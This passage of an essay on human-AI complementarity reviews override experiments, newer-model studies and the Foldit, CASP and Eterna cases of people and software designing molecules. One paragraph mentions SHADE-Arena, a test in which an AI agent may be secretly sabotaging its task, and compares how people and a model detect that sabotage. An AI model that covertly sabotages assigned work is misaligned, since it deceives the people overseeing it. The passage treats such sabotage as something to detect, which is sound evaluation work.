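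Results also varied widely across experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that most of the AI systems in the meta-analysis were classifiers, older than today's leading language models. The size of the average loss may therefore be a poor guide to current systems, but the arithmetic of overriding applies equally to them.

### Learning when to override

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither displaying an AI's confidence nor explaining its answers made a significant difference, though designers often hope these features will help people override the AI more wisely. A possible reason, based on Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition, is that knowing when to override is a separate skill, which people can't learn without finding out whether their earlier overrides were right.

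Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers to see what participants had a chance to learn. The typical experiment was one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, a difference suggestive but not conclusive. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). People who never learn the right answer may be convinced by a good explanation of a wrong one, and feedback could teach them which explanations to distrust.

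This compares different experiments, none of which tested the same task with and without feedback. The ten papers may have differed from the others in some way that made synergy easier. The figure of 0.30 also rests on only 24 comparisons, and its range of plausible values includes zero.

Feedback can also teach people that the machine is nearly always right. They then stop overriding it, which raises the team's score to the machine's but no higher. In three experiments with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to align with the better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This would reduce the losses in the meta-analysis, but to outperform the machine, people would have to learn which of its answers are wrong.

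### Experiments with newer models

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 members of the public on 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, reading, fact-checking and the detection of deception. The researchers set aside one group of questions that the model found too easy, then measured accuracy on 952 test questions. The model got 68.9% right, while a majority vote of the people got 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so an oracle that always knew which of the two to trust could have raised the model's accuracy by about nine points.

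The best practical method added 0.4. It passed a question to people when their confidence and the model's confidence suggested that the model was likely to be wrong. The experiment was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from zero. The method also relied on the model's confidence, which on the three tests of deception separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as a coin toss.

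People and the model noticed different things. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging its task, people spotted warning signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the model was better at catching sabotage hidden in routine operations. People beat the model on only one question set, Hidden Agenda, where they got 50 of 60 conversations right and the model got 49. The participants weren't specialists, and experts might have corrected more of the model's errors on the science questions.

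Shi and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 416 people, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. They chose tasks on which AI models scored below 70% in an initial check, to leave room for people to contribute. Groups of three people, voting without help, were right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so an oracle that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

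Another AI model would have been less useful as a second opinion. On questions held back for testing, an oracle choosing between Sonnet and Gemini reached 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for one choosing between people and either model. The two models' mistakes tended to overlap more than people's mistakes overlapped with a model's. This result supports the value of human answers in particular better than the chess simulation does.

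Shi and colleagues nevertheless found no reliable way to use it. They tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and partner, with several selection rules for each. Even when they picked the best rule after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better partner alone. Some combinations gained, but generally far less than the oracle did.

They also tested whether AI assistance helped people find the errors. In one version, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

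| Accuracy of people's votes | Unaided | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, help from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions, help from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people became slightly more accurate overall but much worse on the questions where Gemini needed correcting. They seem to have moved towards Gemini's answers whether those answers were right or wrong, which resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons between groups and don't prove that the assistance caused the change. But Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure. People improved by 17 points when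 the model was right and by five points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong.

Combining people with a language model improved stock management in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026). The model worked from the recommendations of a standard optimisation method, and a person then made the final decision. These teams scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 scored by the better of two alternatives, in which either a person or a language model used the optimisation method without the other. Luck in the choice of participants is very unlikely to explain the gain, but the experiment included only three inventory problems, so it is hard to know how far the result extends. Stock decisions are repeated and their effects soon become visible, which may have helped people learn when to depart from the advice.

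### How the boundary moves

Ciancarini and Pareschi's "dynamic complementarity boundary" separates tasks where a partnership outperforms its stronger member from tasks where that member does at least as well alone. The boundary moves when machines improve, or when people divide the work differently, change how the partners exchange information, or give a different partner the final decision.

The override arithmetic shows roughly how quickly a better machine can move it. Suppose the person stays at 70% accuracy and is still right on 60% of the machine's errors, as in the first example. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases. Its last column gives the break-even ratio of h to f, which is how many times as likely the person must be to override in a disagreement when the machine is wrong as when it is right.

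| Machine's right answers | Errors the person could correct | Right answers the person could spoil | Score with perfect selection | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 120 | 220 | 920 | 1.8 |
| 950 | 30 | 280 | 980 | 9.3 |
| 990 | 6 | 296 | 996 | 49 |

A person who is even moderately good at sensing the weakest machine's errors will improve its results, but improving on the strongest machine would take almost perfect judgement and gain at most six cases in 1,000. This matches the chess simulation, where practical selectors stopped helping as Leela improved, although the oracle still found some of Maia's moves useful.

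The assumed 60% is much higher than recent experiments found. Unaided people correctly answered about 29% of the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong and 37% of those Sonnet got wrong. As machines improve, that share could fall if the remaining errors are on questions that are hard for everyone, or rise if they are strange failures that a person would notice at once. The formula counts all errors equally, so c and w should be weighted by seriousness where some mistakes are much more serious than others.

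The person can propose ideas and leave the selection to the machine. When Edwards prepared his bishop move against Lobanov, he proposed the idea and his engine checked it. If the idea had been bad, the engine would have rejected it, and he would have lost only some computing time. In the formula, letting the stronger partner decide keeps w close to zero, so the person can be wrong most of the time without doing much harm. This works only if the machine can recognise a good idea that it didn't find by itself, and Edwards's engine needed his help to recognise this one.

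## What can players of the protein game Foldit do that software cannot?

In Foldit, which launched in 2008, people and software divide the work much as Edwards and his engine did. Thousands of players propose shapes for a protein, and the software immediately scores each one. In the game's early years, players found shapes that the software's own search had missed. The AI program AlphaFold has since taken over most of that work. Players also earned high scores for proteins that were unlikely to fold properly, and scientists used these proteins to correct the scoring function.

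### How the game works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, and its function depends on the three-dimensional shape the chain folds into. The order of the amino acids determines that shape because the chain tends to settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy. *Protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick, 2019) divides predicting a protein's shape into two problems: calculating the energy of any given shape, and searching for the one with the lowest energy.

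Foldit calculates energy with Rosetta, modelling software associated with David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. Rosetta adds up separate terms:

E_total = E_vdw + E_elec + E_Hbond + …

The first three terms cover forces between neighbouring atoms, electric charges and hydrogen bonds. Rosetta's developers adjust the terms to match measurements, including the structures of known proteins. Foldit reverses the sign of the total, so a lower energy gives a higher score.

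Searching for the right shape was the harder problem when Koepnick wrote. No computer can try every shape, so Rosetta assembles candidates from short fragments of known proteins. When a prediction failed, it was usually because the search had never reached the right shape, so anyone who could search differently had a chance to improve on it.

Volunteers noticed before the scientists did that people could improve on the software's folding. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that his laboratory borrowed computing time from people's home computers, with a screen saver that showed the protein folding. Some of the volunteers wrote in to say that the computer was doing a poor job and they could do better.

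Foldit players pull on the protein chain with a mouse, run Rosetta's automatic tools and write scripts they can share. The score changes as they work, which gives them the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for trustworthy intuition. But players develop an intuition for what raises the score, which is only as accurate as Rosetta's energy function.

The game saves each player's model every few minutes, so Koepnick could compare how people and software search. A standard automated design run branched twice to explore alternatives, while five players working together on a protein called Foldit1 branched 17 times. Players also accepted large temporary drops in score to reach a new kind of shape, whereas the automated method easily got stuck on a shape that no small change would improve. The comparison covers one automated method of the time, and other programs may search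 more freely.

### The early successes

In 2010, Seth Cooper and colleagues published the first major comparison of players with software. A later review, *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition*, reports more than 57,000 players and concludes from Cooper's work that humans fold proteins better than computers. That conclusion is too broad, because the study compared players with Rosetta, one program of its day.

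The next two results had practical uses. In 2011, players predicted the structure of a monkey virus's protease, an enzyme that cuts other proteins. Crystallographers had failed to solve the structure for over a decade, and the players' model was accurate enough for them to solve it. In 2012, players helped redesign an enzyme that scientists had built from scratch, increasing its activity 18-fold. Both are selected successes, so they don't show how often players failed.

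Designing a new protein is more open-ended than predicting the shape of an existing one. Players started with a straight chain of 60 to 100 identical amino acids and had seven days to invent both a shape and a sequence that would fold into it. *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues, 2019) reports that 56 of the 146 designs tested in bacteria folded into stable structures. Those 56 included 20 different folds, or overall architectures, one of them unknown in nature. The researchers determined four of the structures in detail, and all four were nearly identical to the players' models.

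The successes came from 36 players, so they didn't depend on one or two exceptional people. In a survey, 43% of the 324 design players who responded said they had learned most of what they knew about proteins from Foldit. But the 146 designs were not a random sample of the players' work, because the researchers had first used Rosetta to predict each design's shape from its sequence. They rejected designds if the predicted shape differed from the player's model or if Rosetta found another shape with similar energy.

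### High scores for bad proteins

The first high-scoring designs were useless. Some players built one long helix from just two kinds of amino acid. It scored well on hydrogen bonds and electric charges but had no core. Real proteins fold largely because some of their amino acids avoid water and pack together inside, so without a core, nothing would have held this helix in one stable shape. Other players filled the core with the two smallest amino acids, which let the chain pack very tightly in the model but would probably have let the parts of a real protein slide past one another. Other designs used very large amino acids that touched many neighbours without fitting well against them.

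All three exploited the same gap in Rosetta's score, which measured only the energy of the shape the player intended. A protein folds reliably only if every other shape has a higher energy. Professional designers knew this and avoided such structures from habit, so they had not realised that the software failed to rule them out. Koepnick and his colleagues added rules to the game, such as a requirement that at least 30% of the amino acids lie buried in a core. The top designs then had worse energies but looked much more like real proteins.

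Another exploit revealed an error in the energy function. By 2019 the researchers had asked players to design more varied proteins, with sheets as well as helices, and the designs often bent the chain at angles rare in nature. Rosetta gave these strained shapes good energies. Its usual users had never noticed because they built their models from fragments of natural proteins, where such bends seldom occur. The developers made the penalty for strain steeper, and the correction became standard in Rosetta. They also limited players to 19 common types of turn and gave them better tools for shaping the chain.

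| Round of laboratory tests | Designs tested | Folded |
|---|---|---|
| Bundles of helices, after the first rules | 12 | 6 |
| Helices and sheets, before the correction | 37 | 4 |
| Helices and sheets, after the correction | 97 | 46 |

The success rate for the harder proteins rose from 11% to 47%. The corrected penalty, the new rule and the new tools arrived at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

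This is the clearest case so far of people helping to show that a score doesn't measure the real goal, but it took two groups. The players were trying to win, so an absurd helix with a high score looked like a success to them. Biochemists then recognised that it wouldn't fold properly. They needed their trained intuition to spot the error, though it had also kept them from trying the shapes that revealed it.

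The players' advantage may have come less from intuition than from ignoring professional habits. An automated search that wasn't limited to fragments of natural proteins might have found the same flaws. Koepnick's comparison can't test this, because its automated method was also limited to those fragments, the restriction that had hidden the strain error from professionals.

### What AlphaFold took over

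DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from known structures to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Its second version, in 2020, largely solved the problem for single proteins and was often about as accurate as an experiment, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. Baker and his colleagues had created Foldit to solve the same problem, but by then the game's emphasis had already moved towards design.

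Designing a protein involves inventing a shape for the chain and finding a sequence that will fold into it. Specialised programs now do both. RFdiffusion generates shapes, ProteinMPNN finds sequences that fit them, and programs like AlphaFold predict whether the sequence will fold as planned. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) describes such programs as everyday tools of professional designers.

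Running these tools well still took expertise, but general AI models have started to do it too. Horsman describes a trial in which Anthropic's model Claude used them to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Laboratory tests confirmed binders for 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic reports in *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) that Claude could spend up to $10,000 per target on computing.

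Claude also had about 30,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of instructions. Horsman notes that they covered which tools to use, how designs tend to fail and which scores to trust. People had therefore supplied some of the judgement that the first Foldit designs lacked, but they had written it down once for a machine to reuse. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code, with laboratory evidence that the designs bound to five targets.

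After DeepMind released AlphaFold's code in 2021, Foldit's developers let players submit designs to it from within the game. AlphaFold receives only the sequence and predicts a shape, which the player can compare with the intended one. Rosetta predictions were used to screen the 2019 designs in the same way, but AlphaFold doesn't rely on Rosetta's energy function, so a design that exploits an error in that function is less likely to pass. However, a player who keeps adjusting a design until AlphaFold's prediction matches the intended shape is optimizing for a second score, which may have flaws of its own.

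A recent experiment shows why players might want a second opinion on Rosetta's energies. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked general AI agents to predict protein structures without specialised neural networks. Using Rosetta's energies to pick the more accurate of an agent's two attempts at the same protein was barely better than guessing. The experiment tested prediction, not design, but it suggests that a small improvement in energy means little by itself.

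### Repairing published structures

Since AlphaFold, the best evidence that players still add something comes from correcting mistakes in published protein models. The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of structures determined by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the experiment produces a blurry three-dimensional map of electron density, and a scientist fits a model of the protein into it. Some of the published models contain mistakes. PDB-REDO, an automated project, refits them to the original data, but it makes only changes that are very unlikely to make a model worse.

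Earlier studies suggested that Foldit players are good at fitting models to maps. Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues (2016), in *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, found that players did at least as well as trained crystallographers and automated methods. The researchers attributed part of the players' advantage to software, because Rosetta accounts for more physical forces than the program the crystallographers used. In *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* (2019), players finished four structures in less than 48 hours each. The winners generally folded the chain by hand first and ran scripts towards the end.

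*Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) reports an experiment in which players had a week to improve each of 58 published models, most of them chosen for their poor quality. Players submitted about 80,000 solutions per puzzle on average. The researchers took 100 high-scoring and distinct solutions, refined them with PDB-REDO and kept the one that best fitted the data. They then ran the full PDB-REDO procedure on both that solution and the original published model, and compared the results.

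Starting from the players' model gave better overall geometry in 43 of the 58 cases and worse geometry in 13. The geometry measure combines collisions between atoms with improbable angles in the chain. Fit to the data showed no such trend. The usual test of fit, R-free, compares the model with measurements held back from the fitting. R-free got worse in 29 of the 58 cases, and only eight changes were significant, with four gains and four losses.

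Foldit's score directly rewards good geometry, so the 43 improvements are the less surprising result. They are still useful, because atoms can't overlap in a real protein and several models may fit a blurry map equally well. In one yeast protein, the repair moved an amino acid by 3.2 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre). The researchers found the same amino acid at that point in all 1,522 related sequences they checked, so its position probably matters to biologists, although this doesn't prove that the new position is right.

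The researchers also built an automatic selector, which starts from the players' model unless the original fits the data clearly better. It chose the players' model 42 times. With the selector, R-free got worse in 21 cases instead of 29, but the number of models with better geometry fell from 43 to 33.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from people. PDB-REDO was a cautious baseline, and the researchers didn't test other rebuilding software or try fitting an AlphaFold prediction into the map. They also put the published model through five rounds of refinement in another program, Phenix, before any player saw a puzzle, while the baseline run started from the model as published. The players' side then gained from Rosetta's energy function and from a choice among 100 candidates. A fairer test would give an automated method the same refined model, energy function and number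 of attempts.

Some winning solutions used only scripts and automatic tools, which the researchers take as a sign that automated fitting could improve considerably. Players write many of Foldit's scripts, so a person may still have supplied the method, but anyone can then run the script. The paper's evidence supports the claim that players using Rosetta can improve the geometry of poor models that one conservative program leaves largely unrepaired. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that "the greatest untapped potential for science is that of humanity".

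### Expert groups against automatic servers

A contest called CASP provides evidence from outside Foldit's development team on how people and software compare. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have released the sequences of molecules whose structures were not yet public, and independent assessors have compared the predicted structures with the experimental results. Entrants include servers, which must work without human help, and expert groups, whose members may intervene.

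Expert groups have large advantages over servers. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* explains that servers had 72 hours and couldn't see other entries, while expert groups had two weeks for most targets and could study the servers' answers first. When an expert group wins, extra time, computing power or information may therefore have helped, as well as judgement.

By the 2024 contest, CASP16, people had little left to add to software's predictions for single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants missed none of the folds. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) describes entering the newest AlphaFold twice, once as an automatic server and once with manual help on large targets and small molecules. In CASP's *groups analysis* of more than 80 protein targets, the assisted entry came 23rd and the automatic one 26th,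 with almost identical average scores of 0.33 and 0.31.

Expert groups had a clearer lead on protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, and on RNA, a molecule related to DNA. One laboratory entered both as an expert group, KiharaLab, and as a server, and gives its ranks in *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16*:

| Category | Expert group | Server |
|---|---|---|
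| Protein complexes | 1st | 23rd |
| Single RNA molecules | 3rd | 40th |
| RNA complexes | 4th | 30th |

The ranking exaggerates the gap for RNA because it added up scores and the server entered only 31 of the 44 targets. The expert group and the server entered almost the same number of targets for protein complexes. For these, the expert group generated hundreds of models with several versions of AlphaFold and ranked them by a consensus method. Its members also consulted published research and often built models by hand when AlphaFold's looked unsatisfactory. The ranks don't show how much each step helped, but Elofsson's results suggest that generating many models matters, since the older AlphaFold matched the newer one on complexes when it generated enough of them.

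The best groups in the RNA contest were all human experts, according to *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025). But entrants found an acceptable overall shape for only 21 of 36 targets, and 19 of those resembled a known structure. The AlphaFold server ranked poorly on such targets, partly because it doesn't look up known structures for RNA.

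The top group, Vfold, did unusually well when an automatic search found few related sequences to learn from. For some of these targets, published papers contained sequences or experimental results that the search had missed. Experts who read them had a broken-leg advantage, meaning they knew relevant facts that the software lacked. That advantage will last only until software can find and use the same papers. Experts also predicted T-loops, a recurring twist in RNA, much better than automated methods did. Kretsch and colleagues take this as a sign that experts have knowledge the software hasn't learned. Across all such recurring shapes, however, the best servers did about as well as the experts.

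CASP17, the 2026 contest, registered 195 expert groups and 74 servers. The organisers focused on problems where AI still often fails, including antibodies bound to their targets, RNA without known relatives and very large proteins. Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin won several first places, including one for immune complexes. They don't compare expert groups with servers, so it isn't clear whether the 2024 gap between them has closed. But the team's software, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel, evaluates the candidate structures and selects the best, which is much of what KiharaLab did as an expert group two years earlier.

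## What happened to players of the RNA game Eterna when AI caught up?

Foldit players worked for a score that software calculated, and some of their highest-scoring proteins could never have folded. In Eterna, an online game for designing RNA molecules, scientists also made some of the players' designs in a laboratory, measured them and sent back the results. Players learned from these results to design better than the programs of the time. AI methods have since caught up, with help from a model trained partly on the players' molecules.

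### The design task

RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides and written A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself because G pairs with C, A pairs with U, and G sometimes pairs with U. A run of neighbouring pairs makes a stem, and unpaired nucleotides form loops. Each Eterna puzzle specifies a secondary structure, meaning which positions should pair, and players must find a sequence that folds into it.

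Programs can calculate the likely fold of a given sequence fairly quickly, but finding a sequence that produces a given fold is much harder. Suppose a target has 100 nucleotides, with 30 pairs and 40 unpaired positions. A designer can fill each pair in six ways (GC, CG, AU, UA, GU or UG) and each unpaired position in four, which gives 6^30 × 4^40, or about 10^47, candidates. All of them could form the intended pairs, but a candidate fails if another fold is more stable.

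In the simplest RNA structures, base pairs nest like brackets in a sentence. In a pseudoknot, they cross, so position i pairs with j and k pairs with l, where i < k < j < l. This happens when nucleotides in a stem's loop pair with nucleotides outside that stem. Some natural RNA enzymes depend on pseudoknots, but many design programs can't handle them because they calculate folding as if pairs never cross.

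### From players' rules to a program

*RNA design rules from a massive open laboratory* (Lee, Kladwang and colleagues, 2014) reported the first results from Eterna, which then had 37,000 members. Each week, players voted for eight designs, which the laboratory made and tested with SHAPE, a method that uses a chemical that reacts mainly with unpaired nucleotides. A design's score was the percentage of its nucleotides whose reactivity fitted the target, and players could also see the result for each nucleotide. Players therefore got the kind of prompt, clear feedback that builds trustworthy intuition.

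On the first of six training targets, many of the players' designs scored below 70, while every design by the program NUPACK scored above 90. At that point, players had little to guide them except folding software. With experience, they reached scores above 90 on every target within two or three rounds, and their first attempts at new targets also improved. By the third target, their best first attempt beat both NUPACK and an older program, RNAInverse. On the last two targets, even their median design beat the programs' best. The laboratory tested only designs that players had voted for, so these scores reflect players' skill at choosing designs as well as proposing them.

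Players also wrote down what they had learned as 40 rules. Some matched patterns that biologists already knew, such as a preference for A in unpaired positions. Most were new to the field, including advice on where to put a G inside a loop. Lee and colleagues used a statistical method to find a small set of rules that predicted laboratory scores. It selected five, which they built into a program called EteRNABot.

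The players and EteRNABot then designed RNAs for new targets, with a single round of designs for each target. Both outperformed the older programs. On three of the first five targets, EteRNABot's best design scored within 1.5 points of the players' best, less than the measurement error of about five points. It did modestly worse on the other two. EteRNABot's five short rules therefore captured much of what thousands of people had learned from months of experiments, and anyone with a computer could now apply them.

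### A hundred hard puzzles

Players next studied what makes a target hard to design. *Principles for Predicting RNA Secondary Structure Design Difficulty* (Anderson-Lee, Fisker and colleagues, 2016), whose lead authors were Eterna players, introduced 100 puzzles now called the Eterna100. Folding software checks the solutions, so the puzzles test search and involve no laboratory work. Stanford Medicine (2016) reported that the players' difficulty rankings correlated strongly with how well programs did. Players had also discovered that symmetrical shapes are harder to design, contrary to conventional thinking in the field.

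In most of the experiments on overriding AI, people lacked the skill to predict where a machine would fail. But the Eterna players were predicting which puzzles are hard in general, which is easier than finding the cases a machine gets wrong and a person gets right.

Top players could solve all 100 puzzles when the best of six programs, MODENA, solved 54, according to *SentRNA* (2018). To narrow this gap, *SentRNA* used human strategies to give a neural network a head start. *EternaBrain* (Koodli, Keep and colleagues, 2019) collected 1.8 million moves that players had made on 12 popular puzzles, and trained a network on a smaller set of 30,477 moves by 72 top players on more advanced puzzles.

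The program that finally solved the whole set didn't learn from players' moves. A 2018 program named NEMO, which combined random search with handmade rules, had already reached 95. Cazenave (2025), in *Eterna is Solved*, describes a program called Montparnasse that solved all 100 in less than a day, running 200 searches in parallel. It builds a sequence one choice at a time and picks option m with probability

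p_m = e^(w_m + β_m) / Σ_k e^(w_k + β_k)

where the sum runs over all the options available at that step. The weights w start neutral and change as the program learns from its best attempts at the puzzle. The biases β stay fixed. Cazenave set β to 5 for GC and CG pairs and for an unpaired A, and to 0 for everything else. Before any learning, the program therefore chooses GC or CG for about 99% of pairs, because e^5 is about 148.

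Two of the players' 40 rules give similar advice, but Lee and colleagues note that natural RNA shows the same patterns, so Cazenave didn't necessarily get the idea from the game. Apart from this small hint, the program needed nothing the players knew, though it did need a great deal of computing. *The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* (2026) reports that a later, faster version solved a median of 96 puzzles when given 30 minutes per puzzle.

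Handmade rules have remained surprisingly competitive. *KnitNet* (Panescu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared recent programs on a revised version of the 100 puzzles, allowing an hour for each. NEMO, which uses handmade rules, solved 89 on average. The paper's own system, KnitNet, which combines a neural network with a search that learns from its failures, solved 82 and reached 97 with a longer search. However, NEMO's rules don't work for pseudoknots, where players still had an advantage in the laboratory.

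### The pseudoknot contest

Eterna's OpenKnot challenges asked players to design pseudoknots, and in 2024 players began to succeed at designing new ones. *De novo design of RNA pseudoknots with deep learning* (Townley, Kladwang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then invited automated methods to compete on the same targets. The contest had 57 targets over four rounds.

The laboratory again used SHAPE. *Struct2SeQ* (He and Sun, 2026) explains that the OpenKnot score is the mean of two percentages, one for the whole molecule and one for only the crossing pairs, so a design can't score well by getting the easy stems right and missing the pseudoknot. A target counted as solved if at least one design scored above 90. Townley and colleagues chose that cutoff because SHAPE misjudges roughly 10% of nucleotides in RNAs of known structure.

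| Round | Targets | Proposed by players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 6 | Players ahead of five of six automated methods |
| 2 | The same 17 | 6 | No significant difference |
| 3 | 20 new, up to 100 nucleotides | 10 | Players solved 19, AI methods 19 |
| 4 | 20 new, 117 to 240 nucleotides | Some | Players solved 19, AI methods 19 |

The methods that trailed in Round 1 included two versions of Rosetta, the modelling software behind Foldit, and an early form of gRNAde, a neural network that proposes a sequence for a given three-dimensional shape. The exception was a relative of the protein-design program ProteinMPNN. One target was a natural RNA switch with a long stem that mostly doesn't form without another molecule present. Designs more than 90% identical to the natural sequence all scored below 80, so a good design had to differ more from it. Players managed this with the game's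 tools, intuition and various strategies.

After Round 1, the organisers noticed that a neural network called RNet could predict the laboratory scores, and was especially good at recognising designs that would fail. RNet takes a sequence and predicts its SHAPE result, so a designer can discard many bad designs before anyone makes them. In Round 2, players could consult RNet inside the game, and the AI developers built it into their methods. Every method tested then solved at least 80% of the targets it attempted, as did the players.

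Round 2 reused the old targets, so both sides could also learn from the earlier results. Neither side had that advantage in Rounds 3 and 4, but scores stayed high. One target in Round 3 went unsolved. Across the contest, players and AI methods each solved more than 95% of the targets, and AI had caught up with the players in less than a year.

These numbers are for the best of many attempts. In Round 1, each AI method and each player could submit up to 20 designs per target, so the players as a group may have had many more tries. Individual designs did worse. In one OpenKnot round, about half of gRNAde's designs for ten targets scored above 80, according to *gRNAde* (2023), compared with 35% for the better version of Rosetta. gRNAde later improved. *Generative inverse design of RNA structure and function with gRNAde* reports that it had a 95% success rate in the contest, equal to that of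 human experts.

AI clearly beat the players in only one result. He and Sun trained their program Struct2SeQ to propose sequences by rewarding it when RNet predicted the right pairs. In a second version, the sequences also had to match the SHAPE pattern that the target should produce. On the long targets of Round 4, the second version scored significantly higher than the players (p = 0.024), while the first scored about the same as they did. But Townley and colleagues point out that He and Sun submitted the second version's designs after the first results were out, which gave them extra development time. He and Sun also say that players didn't see the SHAPE constraints that the program used.

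From Round 2 onwards, every player used the AI model RNet, so the contest can't show how far unaided people would have fallen behind, or how much of the players' improvement came from the model. It compared people using RNet with programs using RNet, and adding people made no measurable difference to the number of targets solved.

### A stricter test

SHAPE shows whether a nucleotide is paired but not with which partner, so a design can score well with the wrong pairs. Townley and colleagues checked the pairs in the Round 3 designs by changing nucleotides. If a G and a C really pair, changing either one should disturb the structure, and swapping the two should restore it. The laboratory repeated this test for every intended pair in the best design from the players and from each AI method, which took more than 10,000 sequences.

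A design passed if the test confirmed at least 80% of its stems. AI passed on 18 of the 20 targets (90%) and the players on 15 (75%). Townley and colleagues found the difference not statistically significant, and with so few targets it could hardly have been. The statistical test they used for such comparisons counts only targets where one side passes and the other fails. If there were three of these and AI won them all, two equally good sides would still produce that result one time in eight. AI would have needed to win at least five out of five to bring the chance below 5%. The players may therefore be as good as the AI methods here, or noticeably worse. The AI methods as a group also had several designs per target in this comparison, while the players had one.

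The researchers looked more closely at one target, a shape proposed by players called Kissing Multiloops, which has seven stems with very short links between them. The short links should hold the molecule fairly rigid, which made it suitable for cryo-electron microscopy, a technique that reconstructs a three-dimensional shape from images of many frozen copies. The researchers prepared eight versions: the starting sequence, the players' best design and six designs from automated methods.

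Four of the eight RNAs clumped together or failed to fold during purification, so nobody imaged them. They were the starting sequence, the players' design, Rosetta's design and the one from the first version of Struct2SeQ. A fifth formed all seven stems, but two copies joined together. The other three, all designed by AI methods, folded as single molecules with every stem in place. Their overall shapes matched no previously known RNA structure and differed from AlphaFold 3's predictions. Two also had contacts between distant parts of the chain that the AI methods don't seem to have designed explicitly.

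The players' design had passed the SHAPE test for this target, so its failure shows that laboratory scores can be misleading too. One failure on one target is little evidence about players in general, especially since an AI design failed in the same way. Still, only the AI methods produced confirmed examples of a shape that players had invented.

KnitNet has since found sequences for all 57 targets, and a version of RNet predicts that they fold correctly. One of those targets is the shape that no contestant solved in Round 3. Either KnitNet has found a design that all the contestants missed or RNet is wrong about that shape, and only laboratory tests can determine which.

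### What the players supplied

Besides their contest entries, the players supplied rules, data and targets. Which of these will the next project need people to supply again?

Rules are the easiest part of the players' expertise to hand over to software. Players discovered the five rules in EteRNABot, which could then apply them without the players' help. Something similar happened with RNA sensors, molecules that change shape in response to other molecules. *Compact RNA sensors for increasingly complex functions of multiple inputs*, published in 2025, describes sensors that Eterna players designed for a tuberculosis test that combines the levels of several RNAs into one result. The researchers then wrote the players' strategies into a search program, Nucleologic. After testing only a few of its designs, they had a sensor that performed about as well as the players' best.

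In both cases, people first worked out how to solve a new kind of problem, and then a program took over their method. People are needed again only when the problem changes enough for the old rules to fail. Rhiju Das, the Stanford biochemist whose laboratory works with Eterna, told Inverse in 2016 that some players were excited about automating their ideas because they wanted to move on to harder problems.

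The data had a larger effect, because RNet helped every leading AI method in the contest. RNet came out of a project called Ribonanza, in which Eterna players contributed sequences and about 800 teams in an online competition built models to predict the measurements. According to Das Lab, the project released data on 2.1 million RNA sequences in February 2024. *Ribonanza* also describes a "Pseudoknot detective" round in which players went beyond design and collected natural molecules for which published research gave strong evidence of pseudoknots.

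Varied data is useful because a model trained only on natural RNA may assess artificial designs poorly. Players pursue many different ideas, including bad ones, and RNet's strength was recognising failures. But nobody has reported training RNet without the players' sequences, so we can't say how much those sequences mattered. A simple test would be to train one copy on all the data and another on the same number of natural and random sequences, then compare their predictions for new designs.

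Once RNet existed, AI methods could learn from it without more human designs. For its long targets, Struct2SeQ trained on structures that RNet had predicted for stretches of the human genome, then generated 98,000 sequences for each contest target. According to He and Sun, crowdsourcing can't supply enough sequences for methods that need millions or billions of them. The players' skill had in effect become training data, which would need to be collected again only if the models moved on to molecules unlike any in the data set.

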